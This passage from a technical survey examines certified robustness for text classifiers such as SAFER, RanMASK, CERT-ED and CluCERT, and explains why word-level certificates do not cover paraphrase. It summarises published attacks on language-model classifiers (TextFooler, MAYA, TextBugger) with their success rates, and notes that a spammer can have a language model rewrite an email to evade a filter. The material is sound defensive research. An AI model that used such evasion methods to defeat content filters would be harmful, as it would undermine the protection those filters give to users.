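The certificate applies only to $g$, not to $f$ on its own, so whoever deploys $g$ has to run the whole vote on each incoming text. The classifier $f$ must also handle damaged copies, so engineers usually fine-tune it on them first.

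### Sampling synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with a random choice from a sampling list. The attacker may change every word at once, but is still limited to a list of close synonyms for each. The sampling lists are longer than these synonym lists. To build one, the method follows synonym links from word to word until it has the whole connected group, then keeps the 100 members most similar to the starting word, or all of them if there are fewer than 100.

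Let $P_w$ be the sampling list of word $w$. For each position $i$, let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the list of the original word and that of any synonym the attacker might use:

$$q_i = \min_{w' \in L_i} \frac{|P_{x_i} \cap P_{w'}|}{|P_{x_i}|}, \qquad \Delta = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i.$$

In a small group, all the words share one sampling list. Swapping one for another doesn't change how the random copies are drawn, so $q_i = 1$. Only words from large groups add to $\Delta$. If three words of the film review had an overlap of 0.9 and the other eight had 1, then $\Delta = 1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$, and with two labels the winner would need just over 77% of the vote.

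Longer sampling lists overlap more, but they also fill the copies with less suitable words. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on IMDB with a convolutional network:

| Maximum length of sampling list | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

At 1,000 words, nearly every correct prediction comes with a certificate, but a third of the predictions are wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to the lists growing along chains of synonyms, which groups unrelated words together. The same chaining put "good" and "bad" into one class.

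The method needs only the labels that $f$ returns, so it works with BERT, where it reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB. Ye and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound can be derived from the vote shares of the top two labels alone. A tighter certificate would need information about the network's internals.

Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the lists. Three papers give certified accuracies on IMDB for the interval method:

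| Allowed replacements | Interval bounds | Synonym sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of Jia and colleagues, filtered by a language model | 74.2% | not tested |
| The same lists, unfiltered, in tests by Zhao and colleagues | 68.6% | 69.2% (BERT) |
| Lists of Ye and colleagues | 79.7% | 81.2% (convolutional), 87.4% (BERT) |

Some of the variation may come from retraining and different test samples. But the same BERT-based method scores 18 points lower on the other lists, and the two methods differ by less than that in each row with results for both.

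### Masking words

RanMASK, a method by Zeng and colleagues, does without synonym lists. It keeps $s$ of the $n$ words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. Suppose an attacker has changed $d$ words. If none of those $d$ positions is among the $s$ kept, the original and the altered text produce the same masked copy. The chance of that is the number of ways to choose all $s$ positions from the $n - d$ unchanged ones, divided by the number of ways to choose them from all $n$. As *CluCERT* sets out the bound, this gives

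$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \bigg/ \binom{n}{s}.$$

For the film review with two of its 11 words kept, the requirement rises quickly:

| Changed words $d$ | $\Delta$ | Share of the vote needed, with two labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | more than 68% |
| 2 | 0.35 | more than 85% |
| 3 | 0.49 | more than 99% |
| 4 | 0.62 | impossible |

So the certified radius cannot exceed 3 for any classifier, and reaching 3 requires one that almost always predicts the sentiment correctly from two random words. Keeping more words makes the sentiment easier to predict but increases $\Delta$.

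A certificate based on substitution lists covers attacks that change any number of words, but only to approved alternatives. A masking certificate covers attacks that change a limited number of words to any others, including words that reverse the meaning. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so a text can have one kind of certificate and lack the other.

### Deleting words

Inserting a single word shifts every later word by one position, so the masking argument no longer applies. *CERT-ED*, the edit-distance method of Huang and colleagues, avoids this problem by deleting words and closing the gaps, so the copies don't show any word's original position. It deletes each word independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, usually between 80% and 95%.

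If an attacker substitutes $r$ words, the random deletion removes all of them with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. When it does, the remaining fragments have the same distribution for the original and the altered text, so $\Delta = 1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. Insertions and deletions are harder to analyze because they change the text's length, but Huang and colleagues prove that $r$ substitutions are the worst case among all mixtures of $r$ edits, so the same formula covers every mixture.

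Let $\mu$ be the lower confidence limit for the winner's share and $\mu'$ the upper limit for the runner-up's. The condition $\mu - \mu' > 2(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r})$, solved for $r$, gives the certified radius

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} \frac{2 + \mu' - \mu}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 90% deletion, limits of 99% and 1% give a radius of 6, 80% and 20% give 3, and 70% and 30% give 2. Even a unanimous vote cannot beat $\log_{p_{\text{del}}} \tfrac{1}{2}$, which caps the radius at 3 for 80% deletion, 6 for 90% and 13 for 95%. The length of the text doesn't appear in the formula at all.

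The certified radius is larger against a weaker attacker. If the attacker can only insert words, the formula becomes $\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}}(1 + \mu' - \mu) \rfloor$, and the 99-to-1 vote certifies robustness to 37 insertions, compared with 6 arbitrary edits.

Huang and colleagues ran tests on five datasets, with RoBERTa as the base classifier and 4,000 random copies per certificate. AG-News contains news labeled by topic, Spam-assassin contains emails, LUN contains unreliable news, and SatNews contains satirical news. The last column shows the cap, which follows from the formula.

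| Collection | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without and with smoothing | Median radius | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 80% | 94.8%, 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 93.5%, 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 90% | 98.0%, 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 99.2%, 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 94.2%, 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

The medians are hard to compare because the deletion rates differ. For spam, the median at 90% deletion is at the cap, so the classifier could have supported a higher median if the deletion rate had allowed it. At 95% deletion the spam median rose to 10 with no loss of accuracy, and at 99% it reached 25, though accuracy fell to 84.2%. IMDB reviews are about as long as the emails, but their median at 90% deletion is only 2. An email full of sales talk still looks like spam when 9 words in 10 are missing, but the verdict of a film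 review may depend on one adjective that most random copies won't contain.

Short texts are also harder to certify. If each word of the film review is deleted with probability 0.9, 31% of the copies are empty ($0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$), and $f$ gives every empty copy the same label. If that label is "negative", "positive" can get at most 69% of the vote, and the radius can be at most 1. On AG-News, deleting 99% of words reduced accuracy to 25%, the same as guessing among its four topics.

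RanMASK's median radii in these tests were almost the same, at 2, 2, 6, 6 and 7. But a radius of 6 in edit distance covers far more texts than a radius of 6 in Hamming distance, so Huang and colleagues compared the methods by counting the texts inside each certificate. On SatNews, deletion certified sets up to $10^{10}$ times larger than masking did at the same accuracy. On the short AG-News items, masking did better at high rates, probably because mask symbols preserve the length of the text and the positions of the surviving words.

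A large set has disadvantages too, since it contains mostly gibberish, along with some sensible texts that ought to get a different label. Even a radius of 1 around the film review includes the version with "barely" before "worth", so the certificate would guarantee that both versions get the same label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning, and say this is most likely in sentiment analysis.

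The method is also slower than interval bounds. Certifying one IMDB review took 3.3 seconds on a data-centre GPU, whereas Jia and colleagues certified a thousand reviews in 5 seconds, though on a much smaller network.

### Moving, inserting and deleting embeddings

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) handles insertion and deletion differently. It represents a text as a table with one row per word, padded with empty rows to a fixed length $n$. Every word-level attack then changes some rows, their order, or both. Each kind of change has its own random noise and radius.

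For substitution, the noise favours close synonyms over distant ones, and the radius limits the sum of the replacements' ranks on each word's list of synonyms. A radius of 200 for a 50-word text, for example, allows the attacker to replace every word with its fourth-closest synonym. For reordering, the method shuffles the rows within random groups of size $\lambda$. The radius limits the total number of places that the words move:

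$$R_{\text{order}} = \lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

Swapping "plot" and "cast" in the film review moves each word five places, for a total of 10. If the method shuffles all 11 words together, the certificate covers this swap when the lead in the vote is more than 91 percentage points.

Insertion and deletion combine the two steps. To delete a word, the method empties its row and moves the empty row to the end. To insert one, it overwrites a row at the end with the new word and moves that row into place. A certificate therefore has to satisfy two limits, one on movement and one on the change to the rows. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 90.2% across the four operations, three datasets and two networks, using the best noise setting for each, but they do not give a radius for that figure.

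Huang and colleagues examined how many arbitrary edits these limits cover. Deleting the first word of a text moves its row $n - 1$ places to the end and shifts each of the other $n - 1$ rows by one place, for a total movement of $2(n-1)$. The movement radius cannot exceed $n$, even with a unanimous vote, and $2(n-1)$ is greater than $n$ for any text of three or more words. No certificate of this kind therefore covers the deletion of an arbitrary word from such a text. Huang and colleagues called the resulting edit-distance certificates vacuous and left the method out of their experiments.

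That conclusion seems too pessimistic for deletions from short texts, because the calculation assumes that the text fills the whole table. When many rows are empty, the deleted word's row only has to move to the end of the words, since empty rows are interchangeable. Deleting the first word of the 11-word film review then takes 20 steps, and a 50-row table allows up to 50. The method could therefore cover this deletion if the vote were clear enough and the deletion also stayed within the separate limit on emptied rows.

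Padding doesn't help with insertion. The second limit there is on the distance between the embedding of the inserted word and the one it overwrites. The radii that Zhang and colleagues report are smaller than the largest distance between two words, so some insertions will always fall outside the certified set, as Huang and colleagues point out. In the original paper's results for BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of random insertions drawn from a word's five closest neighbours, but only about 11% of those drawn from its closest 50. Because the certified set is defined by distance in embedding space, nobody can translate it into a promise such as "any one extra word".

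### Adding noise in a semantic space

The names of some newer methods suggest that they certify meaning. Zhao and colleagues call theirs Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing, or CISS. An encoder $s$ maps the text to a vector, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ many times, and a classifier votes on the noisy vectors. An established theorem from image recognition gives the distance within which the vote cannot change:

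$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The certificate holds for a set $S(x)$ if the encoder keeps the whole set within that distance:

$$\|s(x) - s(x')\|_2 \le R \quad \text{for all } x' \in S(x).$$

The theorem allows $S(x)$ to be any set of texts, including paraphrases, but the hard part is proving the inequality. Zhao and colleagues prove it with interval bounds, using a shallow convolutional encoder and the same synonym lists as Jia and colleagues. The certified set is therefore again a product of synonym lists, and a vector within $R$ of $s(x)$ is not guaranteed to correspond to a text with the same meaning as $x$. Later work that draws boxes around whole sentences has the same problem.

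CISS clearly improves on both synonym sampling and interval bounds alone as a certificate against word substitution. It calculates intervals through only a few layers and uses the vote to cover the deep network behind them. On the unfiltered lists, it reached 76.5% certified accuracy on IMDB and 90.6% on Yelp, a collection of business reviews, compared with 69.2% and 80.6% for synonym sampling and 68.6% and 83.8% for interval bounds alone.

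Zhao and colleagues also tested CISS against an attack that both restructures sentences and substitutes words. Accuracy was 74.4% on IMDB and 80.7% on Yelp, about 7 points above the best competitor on each. The caption of the results table calls these accuracies certified, but the abstract correctly describes robustness to such attacks as empirical. The encoder has no proven bound for restructured sentences, so these figures measure accuracy only against the one attack tested.

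### Choosing the important words first

*CluCERT* certifies language models that users can reach only through an interface, and its experiments used ChatGPT-3.5, a model several generations old. A language model first ranks the words of a text by importance and keeps the top $L$. The method then makes 1,000 copies, hiding some of the remaining words in each and filling the gaps with similar ones. It groups the copies by their embeddings, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote within it. The radius comes from the masking bound, multiplied by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

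The radius counts changes to the $L$ selected words, and *CluCERT* argues that this ties the guarantee to the core meaning. But an attacker edits the full text before the selection. Suppose $L = 4$ and the ranking picks "thin cast worth watching" from the film review. The attacker replaces "but" with "yet", and the ranking now picks "plot thin cast worth". This single edit to an unselected word changes all four positions, so a radius of 1, 2 or 3 on the selected words would not cover it.

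A guarantee for the original text also requires a proof about the selection. If each edit could change at most $k$ of the selected positions, a radius of $d$ would cover $\lfloor d/k \rfloor$ edits to the full text. The theorem doesn't establish such a limit, and a general-purpose language model that ranks words on request doesn't guarantee one. In the worst case, $k = L$ and the guarantee covers zero edits. Reusing the selection from the original text would solve this problem, but a deployed filter receives only the altered text, so it can't recover that selection.

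There is also a problem within the shortened text. The masking proof needs the two texts to produce the same copy whenever all the changed words are hidden, which holds if the method fills each gap using only the visible words. To save time, *CluCERT* takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, but looking up a synonym requires the hidden word. If an attacker has changed "thin" to "brilliant", the original's copy might get "slight" in that position and the altered text's copy "dazzling". The two copies then differ even though the mask covered the change, so the bound on $\Delta$ no longer follows.

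The theorem about clustering assumes that discarding copies increases the winner's share and reduces every rival's, in which case the formula gives a larger radius. But the formula is valid only if an attack shifts the filtered shares no more than the unfiltered ones. Suppose an edit affects 100 of 1,000 copies, or 10%. If the filter keeps 500 copies, including all 100 affected ones, the edit affects 20% of the vote. The edit may also change which group is largest. The factor $\gamma$ needs justification too, because the algorithm takes it as an input, and any value below 1 is safe only if it holds for every text in the set.

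*CluCERT* reports average radii of 1.58 on SST-2 (short film reviews), 3.51 on AG-News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. RanMASK, after the same selection step, gets 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. These averages measure how one-sided the votes are, but without the missing proofs they don't establish a limit on what an attacker can do to the full text. Even a valid certificate would be undesirable for mathematics, because the theorem allows any replacement word. A radius of 1 would mean that the model gives the same answer after someone changes "three apples" to "four apples".

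The method does better as a practical defence. TextBugger, an attack that misspells and replaces words, had a success rate of 41.3% against it on SST-2, compared with 52.3% against RanMASK. On AG-News the rates were 29.8% and 47.1%, respectively.

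## Why word-level certificates do not cover paraphrase

Word-level certificates do not cover full paraphrases for four reasons. Some certified sets fix a text's length and word order, which a paraphrase changes. The distances that current methods can certify are too short to include a full paraphrase. Sets wide enough to contain paraphrases also contain texts with other meanings. Finally, nobody has a list of all the paraphrases of a text, or a formula that generates them.

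### The paraphrase is not in the set

A certificate based on synonym lists covers the texts made by choosing one word from the list at each position. These texts all have the same number of words as the original, with each word or its synonym in the original position. The film review has 11 words and its paraphrase "Strong performances rescue a film with little story" has 8, so the certificate does not cover the paraphrase.

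A paraphrase with the same number of words as the original can also fall outside the set. "Although the plot is thin, the cast makes it worth watching" also has 11 words, and ten of them come from the original, but the original's first four words have each moved one place to the right. The set would contain this sentence only if "although" were on the list for "the", "the" on the list for "plot", "plot" on the list for "is", and so on through the first five positions.

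Ye and colleagues leave attacks that use unlisted words to future work. As a simple start, they suggest adding a placeholder for unknown words to every list. This would allow for new words but not for changes in length or word order.

Jia and colleagues name paraphrasing as an example of a change that can fool a model, but they claim and prove robustness only to changes that replace words with similar ones. If a paraphrase changes the text in any other way, the certificate does not establish whether the classifier will label it correctly.

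A second certificate, computed for the paraphrase, would show that the label stays constant around the paraphrase, but not that it matches the original's label. A certificate for one text also gives little information about how stable the model is at nearby texts. *Double Perturbation* (2021) treats this stability as a separate property, second-order robustness. It tests for the property by searching around each test text for a neighbour whose label a word substitution can flip. The models tested include some trained with provable methods.

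### The distance is too large

Edit distance allows insertions and deletions, so it can measure the eight-word paraphrase, which is 11 edits from the original. Even with a unanimous vote, the deletion method of Huang and colleagues can certify $r$ edits only if $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} > \tfrac{1}{2}$, which limits it to 3, 6 and 13 edits at deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95%.

Certifying 11 edits requires a deletion rate of about 94%, since $0.5^{1/11} \approx 0.939$. At that rate, a copy of the 11-word film review keeps 0.7 words on average. More than half of the copies are empty, because the probability of deleting all 11 words is $p_{\text{del}}^{\,11}$, which must exceed one half for the certificate to cover 11 edits. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label wins the vote for every text of up to 11 words. The certificate would be valid, but the classifier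 would no longer distinguish good reviews from bad ones.

Longer texts have the same problem. Suppose a paraphrase of an $n$-word text takes $qn$ edits, so that $q$ is the number of edits as a share of the text's length. The deletion rate must then be at least $2^{-1/(qn)}$, which is close to $1 - \ln 2/(qn)$ for a long text. The average number of words left in a copy is therefore at most about

$$n(1 - p_{\text{del}}) \approx \frac{\ln 2}{q} \approx \frac{0.69}{q}.$$

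The length $n$ cancels out, so for a given fraction of edits the limit is the same for a headline and a 385-word news story. A copy can keep about seven words if the edits amount to a tenth of the text, and 1.4 words if they amount to half. These figures assume a unanimous vote. A vote of 90% to 10% would require deleting more words.

Even light rewording can take too many edits to certify. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a collection of sentence pairs with nearly the same words, includes "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia." Moving two words to the front of this eight-word sentence takes four edits, two deletions and two insertions. At a deletion rate of 80%, no vote margin is large enough to certify four edits.

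The radii that Huang and colleagues measured are small compared with the length of each text. The table gives the largest median radius they found for each collection across all deletion rates.

| Collection | Average words | Largest median radius | Deletion rate | Accuracy | Radius as share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 38 | 3 | 90% | 91.7% | 8% |
| IMDB | 231 | 6 | 99% | 68.0% | 3% |
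| Spam-assassin | 228 | 25 | 99% | 84.2% | 11% |
| LUN | 270 | 19 | 99% | 86.9% | 7% |
| SatNews | 385 | 16 | 99% | 85.8% | 4% |

Masking has a similar ceiling, and its certificate covers only texts of equal length. AG-News items average 38 words. If each masked copy of a 38-word item leaves eight words visible, the share of copies that show at least one changed word, $\Delta$, is 0.21 for one changed word, 0.38 for two and 0.52 for three. Once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.5, most copies contain a word the attacker chose. The proof must allow for the classifier getting all of those copies wrong, so even a unanimous vote on the original is not enough to certify the prediction.

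Showing the classifier fewer words raises the limit, to five changes with four visible words, but only up to a point. With one visible word, $\Delta$ is the fraction of words changed, so no masking certificate of this kind can cover a rewording that changes half of the positions or more. "Although the plot is thin…" changes five of 11 positions, just under half. Covering it would require a classifier that recognises a positive review from one random word more than 95% of the time.

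Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, use a weaker condition for label $c$,

$$p_c - \beta\Delta > 0.5,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of copies labelled $c$ among those that show a changed position. This makes certificates easier to obtain but leaves the ceiling where it was. The left-hand side is the share of all copies that hide every changed word and get the label $c$. Only a share $1 - \Delta$ of the copies hide every changed word, so $\Delta$ must still be below 0.5.

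The paper's estimate of $\beta$ is also somewhat doubtful. The paper averages over randomly chosen positions, finds that the result is close to $p_c$, and uses $p_c from then on. An attacker would choose the positions that matter most, where $\beta$ can be higher. If we accept the paper's figures, the median certified radius is 5 words on AG-News, about 11% of a text. On SST-2 film reviews it is at most 2 words, and reaching 2 lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%.

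Certifying changes beyond $\Delta = 0.5$ requires a further assumption about the classifier, such as the factor $\gamma$ in *CluCERT*'s condition, $p_A - p_B > 2\gamma\Delta$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a unanimous vote would certify any number of changes for which $\Delta$ is below 1, but the guarantee would depend entirely on the unproven $\gamma$. *RobustMask* (2025), a masking certificate for systems that rank search results, still assumes that the attacker changes relatively few words.

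That premise suits an attacker who has to stay close to an existing text. But a spammer can have a language model rewrite the whole email, because the recipient never sees an earlier version.

### Wider sets contain texts with other meanings

Suppose a better method could certify any radius. A radius of 11 around the film review would cover the eight-word paraphrase. It would also cover every other text of up to 11 words, including "A dreadful film", because 11 replacements and deletions are enough to turn the review into any of them. A certificate of that radius can exist only for a classifier that gives all these texts the same label.

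The same is true at every length. A radius large enough to replace all $n$ words in a text covers every text of $n$ words or fewer. This holds for smoothing, interval bounds and any other technique, so better proof methods can't change it.

Smaller sets have a milder form of the problem. The table lists sentence pairs and their edit distances, again ignoring punctuation and capitals. The pairs about flights, the touring team and the bad person come from *PAWS*.

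| Original | Altered version | Edit distance | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin, but the cast makes it worth watching | Although the plot is thin, the cast makes it worth watching | 2 | yes |
| The plot is thin, but the cast makes it worth watching | The plot is thin, and the cast makes it worth skipping | 2 | no |
| Flights from New York to Florida | Flights to Florida from NYC | 5 | yes |
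| Flights from New York to Florida | Flights from Florida to New York | 4 | no |
| The team also toured in Australia in 1953 | In 1953, the team also toured in Australia | 4 | yes |
| Can a bad person become good? | Can a good person become bad? | 2 | no |

The reversed flight is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, so any edit radius that covers the paraphrase also covers the reversed flight. A classifier that identifies the departure city must give different answers for the two directions, so no sound certifier can certify it at that radius. For the film review, a radius of 1 already includes the version with "barely".

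Suppose $S(x)$ contains a text $x'$ whose correct label differs from that of $x$. If the classifier labels both texts correctly, then $f(x') \neq f(x)$ and no certificate exists for $x$. Any classifier that does have a certificate for $x$ must therefore mislabel at least one of the two texts.

Zeng and colleagues exclude those texts from their definition of an adversarial example. An altered text counts only if it keeps the meaning, and they say that people should ultimately judge whether it does. But their proof never uses this condition. It bounds the effect of changing $d$ words to anything at all, so it succeeds only if the label also holds for alterations that reverse the meaning. A proof for the narrower definition would need a way to use the fact that $x'$ means the same as $x$.

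How much this matters depends on the task. Both flight requests belong under "travel", so a topic classifier can treat them alike without error. Huang and colleagues point out that fake news detection, unlike sentiment analysis, usually draws on evidence from the whole text. For spam or fake news, a radius of a few edits may contain hardly any texts that deserve a different label, but it would still be far too small to cover a complete rewrite.

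#### How often small changes alter the meaning

*PAWS* (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) illustrates how easily reordering words can change a sentence's meaning. It contains 108,463 pairs of sentences with high word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. To build it, Zhang, Baldridge and He took sentences from Wikipedia and from questions on Quora. A program tagged each word or phrase by type, such as adjective or place name, then searched for the most natural sentence that kept the same pattern of types but put the words in a different order. People repaired or rejected faulty sentences, and five raters judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair had the same meaning.

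The raters found that 67% of the rearranged Quora questions and 88% of the rearranged Wikipedia sentences were not paraphrases of their originals. These shares do not apply to random word swaps, because the program found an acceptable rearrangement for only about 3% of the sentences and the researchers removed nearly all the harmless swaps of "A and B" to "B and A". Still, most of the altered texts mean something different from the originals, even though they read naturally and use exactly the same words.

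*Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) collects the opposite kind of pair, paraphrases that share as few words as possible. Together the two collections show that no threshold on word overlap can separate paraphrases from other texts, because some pairs with the same meaning share few words and some pairs with different meanings share all of them.

#### Fickle and obstinate models

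A model is fickle if it changes its answer when the meaning of the input stays the same, and obstinate if it keeps its answer when the meaning changes. Researchers also call obstinacy excessive invariance. A robustness certificate rules out fickleness within the set of inputs it covers, but it does not detect obstinacy. A classifier that always returns the same label has the largest possible certified radius, even though it ignores the input.

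The paraphrase detectors that Zhang, Baldridge and He tested were obstinate in this sense. BERT, trained on ordinary pairs of Quora questions, scored over 90% on other ordinary pairs but only 33% on the *PAWS* pairs from Quora. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would have scored almost as well. Adding about 12,000 *PAWS* pairs to the training data raised BERT's score on *PAWS* pairs to 85%, with no loss on ordinary pairs.

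A bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order, did not learn from the extra examples because both flight requests contain the same words, so it cannot distinguish the direction of the flight. Yet a text classifier built this way has a perfect certificate against every reordering of every text, with no computation needed, because it ignores word order.

Random deletion pushes a classifier the same way. At a deletion rate of 90%, the word "barely" remains in a tenth of the copies. The other copies have the same distribution as copies of the original review, so adding the word can shift each label's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points. If "positive" led by more than 20 points before, the certificate guarantees that it still wins, even though the new word changes the recommendation.

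### No list or formula generates every paraphrase

The proofs need a set of texts that a program can analyze. Interval bound methods define this set with word lists, and smoothing usually defines it with a limit on the number of edits. In both cases, a short rule describes a huge set without listing every text in it. At the median radius of 2 on AG-News, for example, a certificate covers more than four trillion texts.

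There is no comparable rule for paraphrases. Checking every text up to some length is possible in principle, since there are finitely many, but it would take far too long. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, there are around $5 \times 10^{51}$ texts of exactly 11 words, and checking them at a billion a second would take some $10^{35}$ years. The program would also need a reliable test of whether each text means the same as the review, and *PAWS* relied on human raters for that.

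A paraphraser does not supply the missing rule, because it produces only some of the possible paraphrases, and a proof about its outputs doesn't cover the rest. It also produces texts that aren't paraphrases. When Iyyer and colleagues (2018) asked people to rate the output of their network and of a back-translation system, the raters judged that between 18% and 22% of the sentences were not paraphrases. Current language models make fewer such errors, but that doesn't ensure that their outputs include every paraphrase.

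Voting over random paraphrases could in principle provide a certificate against paraphrase attacks, because the basic smoothing argument works for any kind of random alteration. Let $T(x)$ be a random paraphrase of $x$. If the paraphraser produced the same distribution of outputs for every wording of the same message, $\Delta$ would be zero and the vote could never change. But the certificate requires a limit on $\Delta$ for every paraphrase $x'$ that an attacker might submit, including odd ones to which the paraphraser responds in unexpected ways. With deletion, this limit follows from simple arithmetic about which words survive, but with a language model as the paraphraser, it would have to come from a proof about the model.

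Anyone can easily test a particular paraphrase by running the classifier on it and checking the label. A certificate is useful because it covers texts that nobody has thought of yet, but proving that guarantee requires a formal definition of sameness in meaning.

### Paraphrases that fall within the radius

Word-level certificates do cover some paraphrases. "Although the plot is thin, the cast makes it worth watching" is two edits from the original. With 80% deletion, a certificate of radius 2 is possible if "positive" leads by more than 72 percentage points. That lead is possible, but it is hard to reach with such a short text because about 9% of the copies are empty and many others contain only words like "the" and "it". Contractions can also fall within radius 2, because changing "What is" to "What's" takes one replacement and one deletion.

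The guarantee is more useful when an attacker rewords a small part of a long text. On Spam-assassin, the median radius at 95% deletion was 10 edits. Replacing a sentence of up to ten words with another of up to ten words takes at most ten edits, so for about half of the emails, the certificate covers every short paraphrase of any one short sentence. It also covers unrelated replacements, but this may do little harm for spam, since changing one sentence rarely turns an advertisement into a genuine message.

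The largest median radius for spam is 25 edits. To stay within it, an attacker would have to leave about nine in ten words unchanged. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits.

### Certified models under sentence-level attack

A model with a word-level certificate might also resist paraphrase in practice, since training on damaged or altered copies of text could teach it to rely less on individual words. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested this with an attack called MAYA, which splits sentences into phrases, generates paraphrases of those phrases and single-word replacements, and uses the classifier's confidence scores to pick the most damaging candidate for the next round.

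The table compares BERT's accuracy on AG-News under MAYA with its accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that only replaces words with synonyms. The last two defences have no certificate. One adds noise inside the network, and the other moves each text's embedding towards the region where embeddings of ordinary texts lie.

| Defence | Certificate | No attack | TextFooler | MAYA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
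| None | no | 95.1% | 36.8% | 4.8% |
| Synonym sampling (SAFER) | yes | 94.4% | 46.7% | 17.0% |
| Masking (RanMASK) | yes | 90.1% | 54.6% | 19.8% |
| Noise inside the network (AdvFooler) | no | 93.7% | 50.1% | 21.0% |
| Correcting the embedding (TMD) | no | 94.4% | 51.6% | 28.0% |

Some robustness carried over to MAYA. Synonym sampling gained 12 points over plain BERT and masking gained 15, similar to their gains of 10 and 18 points under TextFooler. But MAYA still succeeded on 82% of the texts it attacked against synonym sampling and 78% against masking. It also needed fewer queries than TextFooler. Against masking, it used about 200 per text, compared with about 510 for TextFooler. Both uncertified defences did better against MAYA than the certified ones did. These results don't contradict the certificates, because an attack can succeed with text outside the certified set.

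Part of the gain may come from confusing the attacker rather than from stable labels. When Zeng and colleagues ran TextFooler against their masking defence on AG-News, accuracy under attack was 42.7% if the defence averaged the classifier's scores over the masked copies and 55.1% if it counted votes. They explain that voting can mislead an attack that searches greedily by score. A certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how well the search works, but this advantage could disappear against a better search.

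MAYA also mixes word-level and sentence-level changes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrase. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) uses a purely sentence-level version of MAYA and sorts attacks by whether the attacker has access to the classifier's scores, only its labels, or neither. Testing certified models against all three types would show how much of the protection depends on that access.

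Zhao and colleagues report more encouraging results for CISS, their method, which adds noise to a sentence vector, under an attack that restructures sentences and replaces words. The difference from the AG-News figures could come from the defence, the data or the strength of the attack. With so few tests, a certified radius in words is a poor basis for predicting accuracy under paraphrase.

Models trained on attacks without any certificate provide some indirect evidence. Ahmed and colleagues trained Bangla classifiers on altered texts and then attacked them again. The paraphrase attack succeeded 16.4% of the time against classifiers trained on paraphrases alone, and 14.1% of the time against those trained on all five of their attacks, most of which work on words. Training on one attack also reduced the success of others, which suggests that the attacks exploit some of the same weaknesses.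 However, they had not yet run the undefended models under the same conditions, so the size of the total benefit is unknown.

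## Definitions of sameness of meaning

A certificate against paraphrase needs a perturbation set $S(x)$ that contains every text with the same meaning as $x$. Let $x \sim x'$ mean that $x$ and $x'$ have the same meaning, so that $S(x) = \{x' : x \sim x'\}$. Logicians, linguists and engineers have defined this relation in at least five ways, and their definitions give different results even for ordinary sentences.

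### What a certificate needs from a definition

There must be a way to check whether a text belongs to $S(x)$. Otherwise, when a rewording changes the label, nobody can tell whether it refutes the certificate or falls outside its scope. An algorithm that decides membership for every text would be best, but a method that can only confirm membership would still show that some rewordings refute the certificate.

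A proof also has to cover the whole set $S(x)$ at once, so the set needs a short description, like the word lists and edit limits of word-level certificates. The description can cover a larger set $R(x)$ that contains $S(x)$, because a certificate for $R(x)$ also covers $S(x)$. This only works if $R(x)$ contains no text that should have a different label.

The definition should also match what readers regard as the same meaning. If it is too narrow, an attacker can use the paraphrases it leaves out. If it is too wide, a classifier that labels every text correctly may have no certificate.

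It is less obvious whether $\sim$ must be an equivalence relation, that is, reflexive (every text means the same as itself), symmetric (if $x \sim x'$ then $x' \sim x$) and transitive (if $x \sim x'$ and $x' \sim x''$ then $x \sim x''$). A certificate for a single text requires none of these properties, because it concerns only the set of texts that count as paraphrases of that text. But symmetry helps with a deployed filter, which receives the altered text, because it ensures that the altered text's own set of paraphrases contains the original. If the relation is also transitive, all texts with the same meaning share one set, so a single certificate covers all of them.

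Without transitivity, some texts may have to go without a certificate. Suppose $x_0 \sim x_1 \sim \cdots \sim x_n$, and every text in this chain has one. Then

$$f(x_0) = f(x_1) = \cdots = f(x_n).$$

If the two ends of the chain deserve different labels, the classifier either mislabels at least one of them or changes its label between two neighbouring texts. If the label changes, neither of those neighbours can have a certificate, assuming symmetry, though texts far from the change still can. The same problem arose when chains of near-synonyms put "good" and "bad" into one class.

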